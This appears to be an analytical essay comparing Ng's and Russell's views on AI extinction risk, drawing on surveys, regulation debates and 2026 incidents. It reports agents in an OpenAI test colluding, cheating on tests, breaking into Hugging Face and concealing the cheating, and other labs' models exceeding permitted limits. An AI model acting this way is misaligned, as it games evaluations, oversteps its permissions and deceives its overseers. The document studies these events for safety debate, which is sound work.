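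Even Russell's red lines are hard to satisfy. To show by testing that its chatbot defames a real person in fewer than one conversation in a million, a company would need about three million test conversations without a single case. At a rate of one in a million, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would still defame 100 people a day, and under his rule the company would have to withdraw it from the market.

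In his testimony, Russell answered, "If that's not possible, so be it." A drug company that can't show its product is safe may not sell it, however much it has spent and however many patients might have benefited. He also expected the rule to change what companies research, since they would have to make their systems predictable before they could earn money from them. His answer is good for the worst red lines. It is reasonable to keep a system that might copy itself across the internet off the market until someone can show that it won't, because the release may be impossible to undo. His answer is much weaker for defamation, which courts already deal with after it happens.

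The comparison with medicine also makes the task look easier than it is. Drug regulators rely on trials, and a drug can't detect that it is in a trial and behave differently. OpenAI's models covertly broke rules less often when they classified a situation as a test, so a long record of good behaviour in tests might not satisfy a regulator. Russell would prefer a mathematical proof, but he acknowledged that research on formally correct software overlapped only slightly with current AI.

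## The agent break-ins and the calls for a slowdown, 2026

Much of the alarm about AI in 2026 came from an incident that no rule about releases would have prevented, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. In July, the company was testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. According to *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's newsletter The Batch, OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and METR both published reports on the incident. *Think people hate AI now?*, a weekly AI briefing from Transformer, reported that investigators found the agents had collaborated as a "collective".

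The agents were trying to pass a test. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, and they kept attacking Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI's software graded them. They hoped to hide the cheating from the software, which didn't check for it. OpenAI blamed training that had reinforced cheating, tasks that the agents couldn't finish, and agents that adopted goals from one another. The training fault is reward misspecification, which Ng and Russell had studied in 1999 with the example of the circling bicycle.

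Other companies' models also exceeded their permitted limits in security tests. Anthropic's Claude models breached three organisations' systems. Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems, though Google says they stopped each time before finishing. A Meta model changed a real website's database.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop learning from human comparisons, had long expected people to make AI safe as it advanced gradually. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of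 control "in the very near term". Dario Amodei then called for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, but Mark Zuckerberg did not, and President Trump called the fears a hoax.

### Ng: faults to fix

Ng had thought this argument was dying down. In May, he wrote in *Seedance Makes a Splash, Nvidia’s AI-Guided Designs, Robots Learn to Forge*, another issue of his newsletter, that fears of human extinction had lost their force. On 17 September, he told Bloomberg TV that he was "quite dismayed". Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, reported that he wanted the industry to focus on better testing and safeguards. At a conference in New Delhi on 22 October, he described the Hugging Face attack as "engineering problems to be solved".

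His newsletter gives good evidence for this. OpenAI said monitors that track a model's reasoning would have flagged the break-in more than a day in advance, but it hadn't used them because the tests were deliberately lax. Hugging Face analysed the 17,600 actions the agents took in its systems and traced most of them to faulty test setups and monitoring. A skilled person could have found the weaknesses the agents exploited. Anthropic has since cut its internal tests off from the live internet until it can rely on its monitoring, and OpenAI says it has done the same for its riskier research.

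But the newsletter also reports that the agents recognised that the intrusion was out of bounds and unethical, and went ahead anyway. Like o3 in METR's tests, they knew what people wanted and did something else, which further weakens Ng's argument from what models know. Isolation and monitoring limit the damage such an agent can do, but they don't correct whatever made it carry on. Ng's newsletter accepts that developers must also train agents to stop when they can't finish a task within the rules. That is harder than switching on a monitor, because OpenAI's training had reinforced the opposite behaviour.

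Ng also wants people to hold the humans in charge responsible, as in his comparison with the hammer. In New Delhi he added that a single company largely controls the agents, as NDTV Profit reported. The July case fits this argument well, because OpenAI designed the training, chose the lax tests and left the monitors off. Russell also cites the attack as an example of a company losing control, and he told NDTV in September that the agents had tried to take over OpenAI's own computing infrastructure too.

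Ng and Russell disagree about whether assigning responsibility after harm occurs is enough. Zuckerberg has argued that it largely is, because competition and liability give companies sufficient reason to develop AI safely. Liability works for a break-in, where the victim can sue and the company can pay, but it works less well as the harm grows. A company worth a trillion dollars could not compensate the families of ten million people, so the risk of killing a billion would not raise its expected legal costs further, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue.

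### Russell: a barrier across the track

Russell, by contrast, thought a slowdown was not enough. He compared Amodei to a driver who had been heading towards a cliff at 60 miles an hour and now proposed slowing to 40. He told NDTV that the real question was which "absolute non-negotiable preconditions" a system must meet before release. He wanted companies to have to demonstrate that a system had the necessary safety properties before they could release it, and he read Amodei's essay as asking for this too.

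Ng's newsletter also rejected a pause, on the grounds that the solution was better software engineering. Both men therefore think the argument shouldn't be about speed, but for opposite reasons. Russell is too dismissive of speed here. A driver ten miles from a cliff has ten minutes at 60 miles an hour and fifteen at 40, and the extra five minutes are valuable only if somebody is repairing the brakes. Russell's own asteroid argument is that people can't know in advance how long a solution will take, which is a reason to welcome more time.

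A barrier before release would also not cover the tests in which the July attack happened. Russell partly covers this gap, because in the same interview he asked for "cast-iron guarantees" that nobody could even build a system that people would lose control of, a much stricter demand than a certificate before sale. He thought China and the United States could agree on minimum standards, as countries had agreed to ban the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. But refrigerator manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, while companies racing to build superintelligence have no equivalent product to switch to.

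The idea of a barrier has some political support. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act names loss of control in the same passage as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it because it had shown alarming cyberattack capabilities in testing. A couple of weeks later, the government lifted its restrictions and Anthropic put the model back on sale. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman describes the order and a podcast conversation he had with Russell in June, before the Hugging Face attack. Russell told him that the White House had quietly begun talking to AI companies about rules like those for medicines.

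Inspectors at such a barrier would need to know what to test for, but Russell himself argues that people may not understand what a superintelligence could do to them, just as chimpanzees can't understand nuclear weapons. If he is right, no list of tests can cover the worst cases. Ng understandably finds this kind of warning vague.

In November Russell gave NDTV the example of machines turning off the sun for a few days, leaving the Earth a frozen ball of nitrogen and oxygen. This is a poor example. Parts of Antarctica get no sunlight for months each winter, and even allowing for the heat that winds carry there, the lowest temperature on record is more than 100 degrees above the point where nitrogen turns liquid. His examples from September are better because they need no new physics. An AI system could fake signals of a missile launch, persuade two rival powers to fear each other, or use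 the laboratories and factories that people had put it in charge of.

### What each man leaves out of aviation

In aviation, the repeated repairs Ng points to and the certification Russell points to depended on each other. The United States had no federal certificates for aircraft until 1927, more than 23 years after the Wright brothers first flew, and regulators learned much of what to check from crashes. Russell's barrier therefore depends on the kind of record Ng describes. But engineers didn't make all the repairs voluntarily. Public investigators found the causes of crashes, and regulators ordered repairs and grounded aircraft.

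The Boeing 737 MAX shows why aviation needs both. American regulators certified it in 2017 without catching a fault in its flight-control software. The fault contributed to a crash in October 2018, but airlines mostly kept flying the aircraft until a second crash in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide.

Ng's comparison leaves out some reasons AI is harder to repair than aircraft. Airlines fly the same model of aircraft for decades, so a repair stays useful. AI companies replace their models within months, and each round of training can introduce new faults. Inspecting a wing also doesn't change how it bends, whereas the agents in July tried to hide what they had done.

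More importantly, a plane crash can't kill everyone, so aviation could keep learning from crashes until it became safe. Suppose engineers must learn from ten serious AI failures before they can make AI safe, and each failure has a 1% chance of being unrecoverable. The chance of recovering from all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If each failure has a 10% chance of being unrecoverable, the chance of recovering from all ten falls to about 35%. Ng's process works only if people recover from every failure, and nobody has measured how likely that is.

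The failures so far have been survivable. Russell doesn't expect this to last. He argues that a capable enough system would avoid any catastrophe that left people in control. On this view, survivable failures come only from systems too weak to plan that far ahead, so these warnings would stop when the danger is greatest.

That argument overlooks systems that may be able to plan a takeover but would fail at it. The agents in July tried to conceal their cheating from a check that didn't exist, and clumsy attempts like that give people a warning. Russell can answer that a somewhat better planner would wait until it was strong enough. The outcome would then depend on how long AI development stays in the clumsy stage and how much engineers learn from it. Slower development would lengthen that stage, which is another reason not to dismiss Amodei's 40 miles an hour.

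Russell told Gilman that the head of one AI company, whom he wouldn't name, expected governments to do nothing until a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive considered that the best outcome, because the alternative was a larger, irreversible disaster. Russell's examples included a cyberattack that disabled a national power grid or froze a country's financial system for weeks. Waiting for such a disaster would be Ng's process of failure and repair on a terrible scale, and it still assumes that people could make the repair after the first failure of that size.

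Russell's comparison leaves out the test flight. An aircraft maker can't certify a new design without flying it, so pilots test it without passengers, usually away from cities. If the plane crashes, few people die and the engineers learn why. An AI company tries to get the same protection by isolating a system during tests, and in July the isolation failed. A regulator who demands evidence of safety before release needs those tests, but testing a sufficiently capable system may itself be dangerous. Laboratories that handle deadly viruses are a closer comparison than aeroplanes, because they have to meet safety requirements before the research begins.

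### One in 10 million a year

Russell has also used nuclear power as a comparison to suggest how safe AI should be. In February 2026 he said European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. Regulators set different limits for damage to a reactor's core and for a large release of radiation, so the right figure depends on which failure he meant. He compared the one-in-10-million limit with AI companies' and their engineers' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, and Mint quoted him as concluding that "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

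The factor of 50 million can't be right, because even certain extinction would be only 10 million times a limit of one in 10 million. In November Russell told NDTV that company heads put the risk at 10% to 50%, which is one million to five million times the limit. The reported factor is ten times the top of that range, so either Russell misspoke or the report is wrong.

The comparison also sets a yearly limit against a total risk, which has to be divided over some period before the two can be compared. Hubinger and Ng each gave a period. Ng had reached his estimate for the Senate by multiplying the probabilities of three steps, and the table also includes the version in which the last two steps each have a 50% chance.

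| Estimate of the risk of extinction | Total risk | Average risk per year | Compared with Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2023 | 1 in 10 million over 100 years | 1 in a billion | 100 times lower |
| Ng's method, last two steps at 50% | 1 in 4,000 over 100 years | 1 in 400,000 | 25 times higher |
| Hubinger, 2026 (lower bound) | 10% over 10 years | about 1 in 95 | about 105,000 times higher |

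Ng could therefore accept Russell's standard and say that AI already meets it. If most of Hubinger's 10% risk fell in a single year, such as the year superintelligence arrived, that year's risk would be close to a million times the limit.

The limit is also lenient when applied to extinction. Russell gave Gilman a figure of about 4,000 deaths for Chernobyl. A plant with a one in 10 million yearly chance of such an accident causes an average of 0.0004 deaths a year. The same chance of killing eight billion people causes an average of 800, two million times as many. A standard that protected each life equally would have to limit the risk of extinction to about one in 20 trillion a year, and Ng's estimate is 20,000 times higher. Nobody could demonstrate that a technology was that safe, and a regulator might reasonably accept more risk in return for large benefits.

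Nuclear engineers can calculate small risks because they have records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail. The estimates in the table are not based on comparable records. Ng asked Congress in 2023 to fund agencies to calculate AI risks properly, and Russell wants regulators to demand such calculations from companies, so the two could support much of the same work.

The incidents of 2026 offer a little evidence for such a calculation. Ng's first step requires a leading system to adopt a goal that involves wiping out humanity, whereas the agents in July had the much narrower goal of passing a test. Their conduct still weakens his main reason for thinking that step unlikely. His second step relies on the other leading systems to catch a rogue one. In July, some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. They all belonged to OpenAI, so this doesn't show how another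 company's systems would have reacted. But models from four companies exceeded their permitted limits in tests, which makes it less plausible that each would reliably guard against the others.

### Publicity, investors and competitors

Ng thinks that the warnings are wrong and that companies profit from them. In New Delhi he named three ways they do. Warnings bring publicity, because people talk about a company that says its product could end the world. They attract investors, who conclude that the technology must be very powerful. They also encourage governments to restrict freely available models, which threaten companies that have spent billions of dollars on their own models.

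Ng told the Senate forum in 2023 that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder". He made the points about regulation and investment in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, so he did not invent the accusation to explain away the events of 2026. He also does not apply it to everyone. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), he wrote that he respected the honesty of people who sincerely feared extinction, but objected to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI.

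Russell replied in September that people should take the warnings at face value. He said that Altman was warning of extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed and when he had nothing to gain, and that more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies had signed a letter describing an enormous risk to humanity. Russell added that in 1951, when there were no technology companies to own shares in, Alan Turing expected machines to take control. A few such companies did exist, including Ferranti, which delivered one of the first commercial computers to Turing's university that year, but nothing suggests that Turing had a stake in it.

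These examples show that the fear is older than the companies and that people can hold it without being paid to. They are weaker evidence of why a company repeats it now. Altman may have been sincere in 2015 and may still be, but he may also have noticed that the warning helps to raise money.

The evidence about September mostly counts against a planned campaign. Coxon's resignation post reached 150 million views, and Constantin found that the posts that followed were imitative rather than coordinated. Lambert (2026) wrote in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that Coxon was "totally unaware" of what he was about to set off. Zvi adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their staff from discussing extinction, and that the most worried employees keep resigning so they can talk. A company that wanted the publicity would presumably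 let them talk while they still worked there.

That argument works better for employees than for their bosses, since Amodei and Altman have spoken freely. They also had much to gain. Anthropic was preparing a share sale for late September or early October that could raise more than $100 billion, according to Transformer. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the alarm might be marketing ahead of such sales. People who dismiss the warnings can have interests too. Jensen Huang, who called them "made up", runs Nvidia, whose chips would be less valuable in a slowdown.

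The dispute over motives doesn't settle whether AI could cause extinction, because a company can profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one. But it does affect Russell's comparison of AI with nuclear power, because his percentages for AI risk come from the companies and their engineers. If Ng is right that companies exaggerate the danger, those estimates are weak evidence. Russell's argument that people may be unable to correct a system more capable than themselves doesn't depend on the estimates, and he was making it in public before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

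## Explanations of the disagreement, tested against the cases

Money might explain the disagreement between Russell and Ng, but so might when they expect human-level AI or whom they have worked with. Other developers of inverse reinforcement learning help to test these explanations, because they have the same technical background but different careers.

### Eight other developers

Two documents record what many AI researchers think about extinction. One is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which Russell signed in 2023 and which is published with a list of its signatories. The other is *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, which Russell, Bengio, Hinton and 22 others published in *Science* in 2024. It warns that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, which could end in human extinction.

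| Researcher | Contribution | Recent work | Public position on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieter Abbeel | Apprenticeship learning with Ng, assistance games with Russell | Berkeley and Amazon | Co-wrote the Science article |
| Brian Ziebart | Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning | University of Illinois Chicago | Signed the 2023 statement |
| Drew Bagnell | Maximum margin planning, and maximum entropy with Ziebart | Aurora, a self-driving lorry company | None known |
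| Anca Dragan | Assistance games with Russell | Berkeley and Google DeepMind, where she works on safety | Signed the statement and co-wrote the article |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Assistance games and the off-switch game | MIT | Signed the 2023 statement |
| Chelsea Finn | Learning rewards with neural networks | Stanford and Physical Intelligence, a robotics company | None known |
| Sergey Levine | Learning rewards with neural networks, with Finn and Abbeel | Berkeley and Physical Intelligence | None known |
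| Paul Christiano | Learning from people's comparisons | US AI Safety Institute, as of 2025 | Sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control |

Bagnell, Finn and Levine are listed as "None known", but they may think the risk is large, small or outside their expertise, and they may have signed something that few people noticed. The source for Christiano's job is *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and he may have changed jobs since. In a 2023 blog post, he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover.

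Five of the eight have publicly treated the danger as serious, and none is known to have dismissed it as Ng does. This doesn't show that most developers of the method agree with Russell. The eight aren't a random sample, since they are among the best-known people in the field, and people who worry about a risk are more likely to write about it. Even in a random sample, five out of eight would be consistent with anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths of all developers treating the danger as serious.

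These researchers' views aren't independent either, because some of them trained others. Abbeel was Ng's student, and later supervised Finn (with Levine) and Hadfield-Menell (with Russell and Dragan). Bagnell helped supervise Ziebart.

Ziebart's case is the most informative of the eight because he developed his method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, at Carnegie Mellon, outside Russell's group. The method deals with both of the difficulties that Ng and Russell left open in 2000: many rewards fit the same behavior, and people make mistakes. It assumes that the probability of a person choosing a route rises exponentially with the route's reward, so people usually choose well but sometimes don't. If there are two routes, with rewards of 2 and 1, a driver takes the better one about 73% of the time. Ziebart and his colleagues used this to predict the routes of taxi drivers. That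 work seems unlikely to lead anyone to worry about extinction, and we can't tell his reasons from his signature.

This group is small, but it is enough to show that working on inverse reinforcement learning doesn't lead everyone to the same view of the risk of extinction, since Ziebart and Abbeel don't dismiss it and Ng doesn't fear it.

### How divided the field is

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio describes the latest survey in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group ran that survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

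The researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Nearly half therefore gave less than 10%, so Ng is not unusual in thinking the risk is fairly low. But the estimate he gave the Senate was one in 10 million, a million times lower than the median. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since his covered only extinction within 100 years, while the survey also counted a lasting loss of control and set no time limit.

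About 760 people gave 10% or more, which is 4% of those AI Impacts invited. Nobody knows what the people who didn't answer think. Self-selection can matter a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, their median answer to a very similar question was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend a talk about extinction are not typical, though the two surveys also differed in timing and wording.

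Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among those who declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. The survey could also be biased in the opposite direction. As Portfolio notes, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers publish less than they used to, and some of the loudest warnings of 2026 came from those companies.

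Most respondents also didn't consider a rogue AI the most pressing problem. When asked about the next 30 years, 83% said false information, such as deepfakes, warranted substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Someone can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still be more concerned about other problems.

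### Money and position

Ng earns money when people study AI and build things with it. He founded DeepLearning.AI and leads AI Fund, which starts new AI companies. *The Future of AI Agents with Andrew Ng* (2026) lists him as chairman of Coursera, and he joined Amazon's board in April 2024. These businesses could lose students and customers if people fear AI. Restrictions on open models could raise the cost of starting the kind of company AI Fund invests in.

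If these interests determined Ng's views, he would oppose whatever rules hurt his businesses. His campaign against SB 1047 fits this explanation. His proposal for stricter rules on risky applications doesn't fit it well, because many of AI Fund's companies make applications. Amazon, on whose board he sits, is also a major investor in Anthropic. If warnings of extinction attract money to AI companies, as Ng says, then Amazon benefits from warnings that he calls science fiction.

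Ng compared AI risk to overpopulation on Mars nine years before he joined Amazon's board, but he was already Baidu's chief scientist and a co-founder of Coursera, so the dates don't rule out bias. He never spoke publicly about extinction before he had a stake in AI's popularity, so nobody can compare what he said with and without one.

Russell has interests on the other side. Open Philanthropy, backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave his centre about $5.6 million in 2016 and another $11.4 million in 2021. Moskovitz also signed the extinction statement. Russell's centre would find it harder to ask for a third grant if it concluded that the danger was negligible.

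In May 2026 Russell was also a paid expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) gives his fee as $5,000 an hour. The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour, Highlights AI Risks* adds that the rate fell to $1,500 after 40 hours and that he expected about $235,000 in total, which implies about 63 hours of work. AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, which repeats The Verge's live coverage, gives the initial rate as $4,000.

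Musk's own AI company competes with OpenAI, so Russell took money from one rival to testify against another. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026), he was the only expert Musk's side called on AI technology. But he told the court that the "winner take all" struggle to control AI was itself a threat to humanity, a criticism that also applies to Musk's company.

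The timeline favours Russell more than Ng. Russell gave his first public talk on the subject in 2013, three years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to his centre and more than 12 years before the trial. The money can't have caused a view he already held. It may have made him less likely to change that view, and the same could be true of Ng.

Neither man's income affects whether his argument is right.

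### Teachers, colleagues and kinds of work

Ng's view resembles that of his doctoral supervisor, Michael Jordan. In a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, Jordan compared AI with the construction of buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed. Some collapsed, and people gradually developed the principles that made later ones safe. Ng tells nearly the same story about aeroplanes.

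However, several of Ng's own students and junior colleagues are not sceptics, which counts against the idea that researchers take their views from their teachers. Abbeel co-wrote the Science article with Russell. Ian Goodfellow, who studied with Ng at Stanford, and Ilya Sutskever, who briefly worked in his group there, both signed the 2023 statement. So did Dario Amodei, who worked for Ng at Baidu.

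Current colleagues seem to explain a little more. Abbeel, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell all worked with Russell on assistance games, and all three later put their names to a warning. But people also choose colleagues who share their concerns, and Russell's new centre would have been an obvious place to apply for a student who already feared advanced AI in 2016. Levine also works at Berkeley and does not speak out.

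Ng and Russell's work does not fit the related suggestion that theorists worry about ideal machines, while people who build products know how limited real ones are. Ng helped to prove the theorem on reward shaping, and Russell helped to build software that analyses seismic signals for the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty.

Many of the strongest warnings have also come from people who build the most capable systems, such as Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon at Anthropic. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI will develop like a normal technology, is a professor at Princeton. Three of the eight developers in the table have no known statement, and all three helped found robotics companies, but so did Abbeel, who has made a statement.

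For his 2025 paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Severin Field, then on a research fellowship in Cambridge, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The 111 who responded, about 10%, rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57 on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The direction of that difference fits the explanation, but only about 14 people in industry seem to have answered, and chance would often produce a difference of 0.3 in a group that small. Safety researchers differed far more from both groups, averaging 1.57. But there seem to have been only seven of them, since all their averages are multiples of one-seventh, and most had taken part in the fellowship programme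 that funded the survey.

Building products may still affect which systems a person thinks about. Ng and Hubinger both build things, but they see different kinds of failure. Ng mostly deals with companies that use AI models to process documents or answer customers, where a mistake loses someone an order. Hubinger works with models whose developers are trying to make them do AI research.

### When human-level AI will arrive

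Ng's 2015 comparison with Mars suggests a simpler explanation, that he isn't worried because he expects human-level AI to take a very long time. Many researchers have reasoned this way. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that general AI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

Ng has since shortened his forecast, so we can check whether his view of the risk changed with it. In 2015 he spoke of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. In a talk at Stanford in 2023 he said general AI was still decades away, perhaps 30 to 50 years or longer. In February 2026 he again said decades, as PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reported.

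If Ng had relied mainly on general AI being far off, a fall in the expected wait from centuries to decades should have alarmed him, but it didn't. His Senate estimate, also from 2023, covered 100 years. He must have thought general AI had a good chance of arriving in that time, yet he still put the risk at one in 10 million. By then he was relying on other arguments, such as that language models already understood what people wanted.

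This is strong evidence that timing isn't the whole explanation, but timing may still be part of it. Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He began to warn the public at about the same time. Ng's present forecast is close to the one Hinton abandoned, and Ng hasn't yet had to say what he would think about the risk if he expected such machines in five years.

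The forecasts also depend on what counts as human-level AI. Ng uses the term for AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, including learning to drive. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, Ng (2026) proposed a test in which a judge trains the system for a job over several days, as an employer would train a new worker, and compares its work with a skilled person's. This is a sensible way to check a company's claim that it has built general AI, but a poor way to predict when AI will become dangerous, because a system could be far better than any person at breaking into computers and still make a bad trainee in a call centre.

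AI Impacts found an even larger effect of wording. In its latest survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For a question about when machines could do every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why they differ by 56 years. A reader who saw only one of these answers might take the group for believers in fast progress or for Ng's supporters, depending on the question.

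Changes in the expected date don't closely match changes in the expected risk, either:

| Survey | 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply | Median probability of extinction or severe loss of power |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

The date moved most between 2022 and 2023, when the median risk stayed the same. The next year the median risk doubled and the date moved by only five years. This is a rough test because each survey had different respondents and people tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, but it suggests that Ng isn't unusual in bringing his forecast forward without becoming more worried.

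Russell's asteroid example implies that his concern doesn't depend on the danger being near. He told AFP in September 2026 that fears of extinction don't apply to current systems, and that he thought people misusing AI were the greater risk for the next year or two (published in Prothom Alo as *Doomsday tech*).

The clearest evidence on timing comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 to read each other's arguments and look for the sources of their disagreement. The worried participants were specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters.

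The median estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. Yet both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically important areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried participants. So their disagreement about extinction can't have come from the sceptics doubting that such AI would exist this century.

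### Tools and agents

Ng compares AI to a hammer and an electric motor, while Russell compares people facing superintelligence to chimpanzees facing people. Field describes a similar division among his respondents, between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

People who agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to agree that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Safety researchers rated the claim that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI 1.29 out of 5 on average, while academics rated it 2.93.

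This describes Ng and Russell better than any of the explanations so far. Ng expresses the tool view when he says it makes no sense to treat AI as if it had a soul, and Russell's off-switch game is about an agent that has a reason to stay on. But the two labels partly restate the disagreement. Someone who thinks people can always turn AI off will naturally call it a tool, so the label can't explain why he thinks that.

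The labels also make the camps look more separate than they are. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. The figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Ng came close to this position in 2015, when he said that somebody should work on long-term safety but that it wasn't his cup of tea.

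In an interview with Fast Company, reproduced in QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026), Ng predicted that the next phase of the industry would belong to *agentic* systems, which carry out a series of steps on their own. He expects them to automate office work. He still considers a program that chooses its own next step a tool, because a person started it and can stop it. Russell disputes whether the person can still stop it.

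Field suggests that some sceptics haven't come across the main ideas. One of these is *instrumental convergence*, the expectation that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Of his respondents, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks were overstated, with a correlation of −0.23.

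A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. It also doesn't show which came first. People who fear advanced AI have more reason to read about it and so to learn the terms.

This explanation fits Ng poorly because he has heard the arguments. He wrote papers on reward functions with Russell, spoke at a symposium where Shane Legg listed open safety problems, and in 2023 interviewed people who feared extinction. Afterward he called their arguments vague, though he may have missed something in them.

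Two experiments suggest that his reaction is common. Field asked each respondent to read one of four short texts, one of them an excerpt from Russell's 2014 comment *Of Myths and Moonshine*. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing of the four, but the survey detected no clear change in their beliefs. In the longer experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, weeks of argument didn't bring the two groups substantially closer either. As the journalist Dylan Matthews pointed out in Vox, participants were exposed to a great deal of new information and opposing opinions, so a lack of either can't be what divided them.

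### Trust in repeated correction

The remaining explanation is that Ng trusts engineers to keep correcting AI's faults as systems become more capable, and Russell doesn't. If so, the two could agree about every fault in today's systems and still disagree about the risk of extinction.

This explanation fits their reactions to the attack on Hugging Face. Both took it seriously, but only Ng thought ordinary engineering could deal with it. The explanation also fits their views on policy, since Russell wants proof of safety before release and Ng doesn't think AI models need it.

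Ng's career gives him good reason to be confident, since repeated correction worked well for his helicopter team. Russell has spent much of his career on cases where an agent's reasoning leads it to act against the people who built it. Each may naturally expect future problems to resemble the ones he knows best.

But Abbeel's case shows that experience alone doesn't explain the disagreement. He flew the same helicopters, adjusted the same reward weights and watched the same repairs succeed. He then worked with Russell on the off switch and put his name to a warning that people could permanently lose control of AI. He seems to have found no contradiction between that warning and his earlier experience. A safety pilot could always take over the helicopter, while the warning concerns systems that people might be unable to take over.

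Christiano's case tests the explanations differently, because he long shared some of Ng's confidence in gradual progress. His September 2026 warning, which Semafor reported, shows that a person can believe in repeated correction and still come to doubt that it is keeping up. Ng did not develop that doubt, although he saw the same year's incidents.

The adversarial collaboration supports the same explanation. Its researchers asked both groups when AI would displace people as the main force determining what happens in the world. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Since both groups expected very capable AI by 2100, the sceptics must have thought that people would remain in charge of machines cleverer than themselves for centuries. Ng's analogies of the hammer and the aeroplane imply much the same view.

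The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. Asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group gave 40%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) describes this as one of the study's most thought-provoking results. The question covers more than extinction, which accounts for part of the rise from the sceptics' 0.12%, but many sceptics evidently didn't think control would last for ever. They thought there would be a long time to keep correcting mistakes.

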